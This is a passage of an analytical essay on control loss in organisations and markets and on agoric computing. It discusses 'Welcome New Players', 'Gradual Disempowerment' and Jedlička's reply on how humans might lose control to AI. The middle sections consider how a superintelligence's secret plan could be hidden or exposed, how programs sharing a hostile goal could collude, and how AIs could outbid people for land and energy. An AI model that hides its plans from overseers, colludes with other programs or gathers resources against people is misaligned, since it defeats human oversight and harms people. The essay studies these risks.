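Williamson thought control would decline even if everyone had the same goals, because messages change as people pass them on. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the result was recognisably a cat. Shared goals therefore wouldn't fully protect a superintelligence from this problem. The loss at each step could be far smaller than among people, because software can pass on a message exactly and a copy can send its whole memory along with an order. But the recipient still has to interpret the order in circumstances that the sender didn't foresee.

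The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed the formula, arguing that errors add up instead of multiplying and that good monitoring can reduce them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, because monitoring can't make a copy more faithful than the original. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* finds, in a model of social influence, that contact between people at the same level can limit the loss. Copies working side by side could compare their orders in this way.

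Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the people at the top have too little accurate information to diagnose what is wrong. Their evidence is a simulation of their own equation, which shows only that such a decline is possible.

The centre can recover lost control more easily in a hierarchy than in a market. A department that misreads its orders does not gain the power to refuse the next ones, and the centre can replace its managers as soon as it notices the mistake. But an agent that has earned half the money in a market can keep it even after the centre notices how much it holds, unless the rules already provide for taking it back.

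### A long and secret plan

Suppose the centre has a plan that needs 40 of its 100 machines for 200 rounds, and it wants to keep the plan secret from the other programs. A scheduler could reserve the machines, and the centre would need to disclose the plan only to the scheduler.

In a market, the centre has to buy the machines its plan needs. If there are 100 machines and the other programs spend 60 per round in total, each machine costs 0.6 before the plan begins. To get 40 machines, the centre has to raise the price to 1, so that the others can afford only 60. The plan then costs 40 per round, or 8,000 over 200 rounds, and every trader can see that the price has risen by two-thirds. In Hayek's example, users of tin didn't need to know why its price had gone up, but a curious trader in the machine market could try to find out. The centre could hide its demand by buying gradually, but that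 would delay the plan.

Some plans also need resources that only particular owners can supply. If a plan is worth 100 and needs the consent of five owners, each of them can demand most of the 100, because the plan fails if any one of them refuses. Owners who learn that the centre has already spent money on the plan can ask for even more.

Private investors are unlikely to fund such a plan on the centre's behalf if it pays off late. If money grows by 5% a round, a project that returns nothing for 100 rounds must then return about 131 times its cost to match an ordinary investment. The centre can pay for the project itself, but only while it still has enough money.

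These difficulties are an advantage for people worried about what a superintelligence might secretly do. A hostile plan would need the cooperation of more independent programs, and would leave traces in prices and accounts that outsiders might be able to read. But this protection fails if all the programs share the hostile goal, because they would have no reason to charge each other more or expose the plan. Encapsulation could also help a single program hide its own plan from the centre and the public.

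### Two views of dispersed control

Mark Miller came to see the centre's loss of control as the main attraction. He wrote a book about it with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, and Duettmann (2024) published an updated version, *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests fairly well, because people mostly deal with each other voluntarily. It says civilisation's safety depends on having no utility function, since no single goal can then override all the others. It proposes adding AIs to this system as new participants and not building one AI that rules everything.

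The chapter's model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design the best possible government. They divided power between institutions that would obstruct each other, and accepted that this would make government slower. The chapter also warns that a single dominant AI would be dangerous even before it existed, because a country that believed a rival was about to build one would have reason to attack first, even if the belief was false.

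Voluntary cooperation can break down if one participant grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is. The agent in the compounding example reaches that point within about 95 rounds. The case for agoric computing therefore depends on something that stops wealth from concentrating, and the available remedies all have drawbacks.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that people will lose control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AIs did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

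People could lose control of the economy without any AI seizing power. A company that kept strict human oversight would lose business to competitors that let AIs make decisions faster. The economy could grow quickly, and people could even become richer, while their share of economic decisions shrank towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

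*Welcome New Players* answers this last fear with comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by specialising and buying the rest from them. This argument shows that trade would continue, but people might not earn enough from it to live. Suppose a person's best work earns 3 a day, and an AI could earn 5 a day from the land and energy needed to keep that person alive. The AI might pay 3 for the work, but the person couldn't afford the land and energy.

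Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both arguments depend on the fact that a market serves whoever has money to spend in it. Miller and Drexler's claim that consumers' choices would make computational markets serve human purposes was safe when all the consumers were human, but it remains true only if people keep a large share of the spending. Redistribution could provide that share, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would shift the problem to the state. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have a reason to listen to them, and would have less reason if they were funded by AI profits and handed out income instead. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence.

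Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this scenario leaves out resistance. In Jedlička's view, its feedback loops only reinforce the decline, whereas people who felt threatened would organise, pass laws or refuse to use the technology. Wars and political movements have often redirected technology. Jedlička also thinks fear of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the AI arrives, which resembles the warning about first strikes in *Welcome New Players*.

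Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and fight back. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states with AI police could prevent protests. Jedlička is right that they give resistance little weight, but doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be or whether it would come in time. Timing matters because, as in the compounding example, a growing share can look small until late, and few people will have seen a reason to resist before then.
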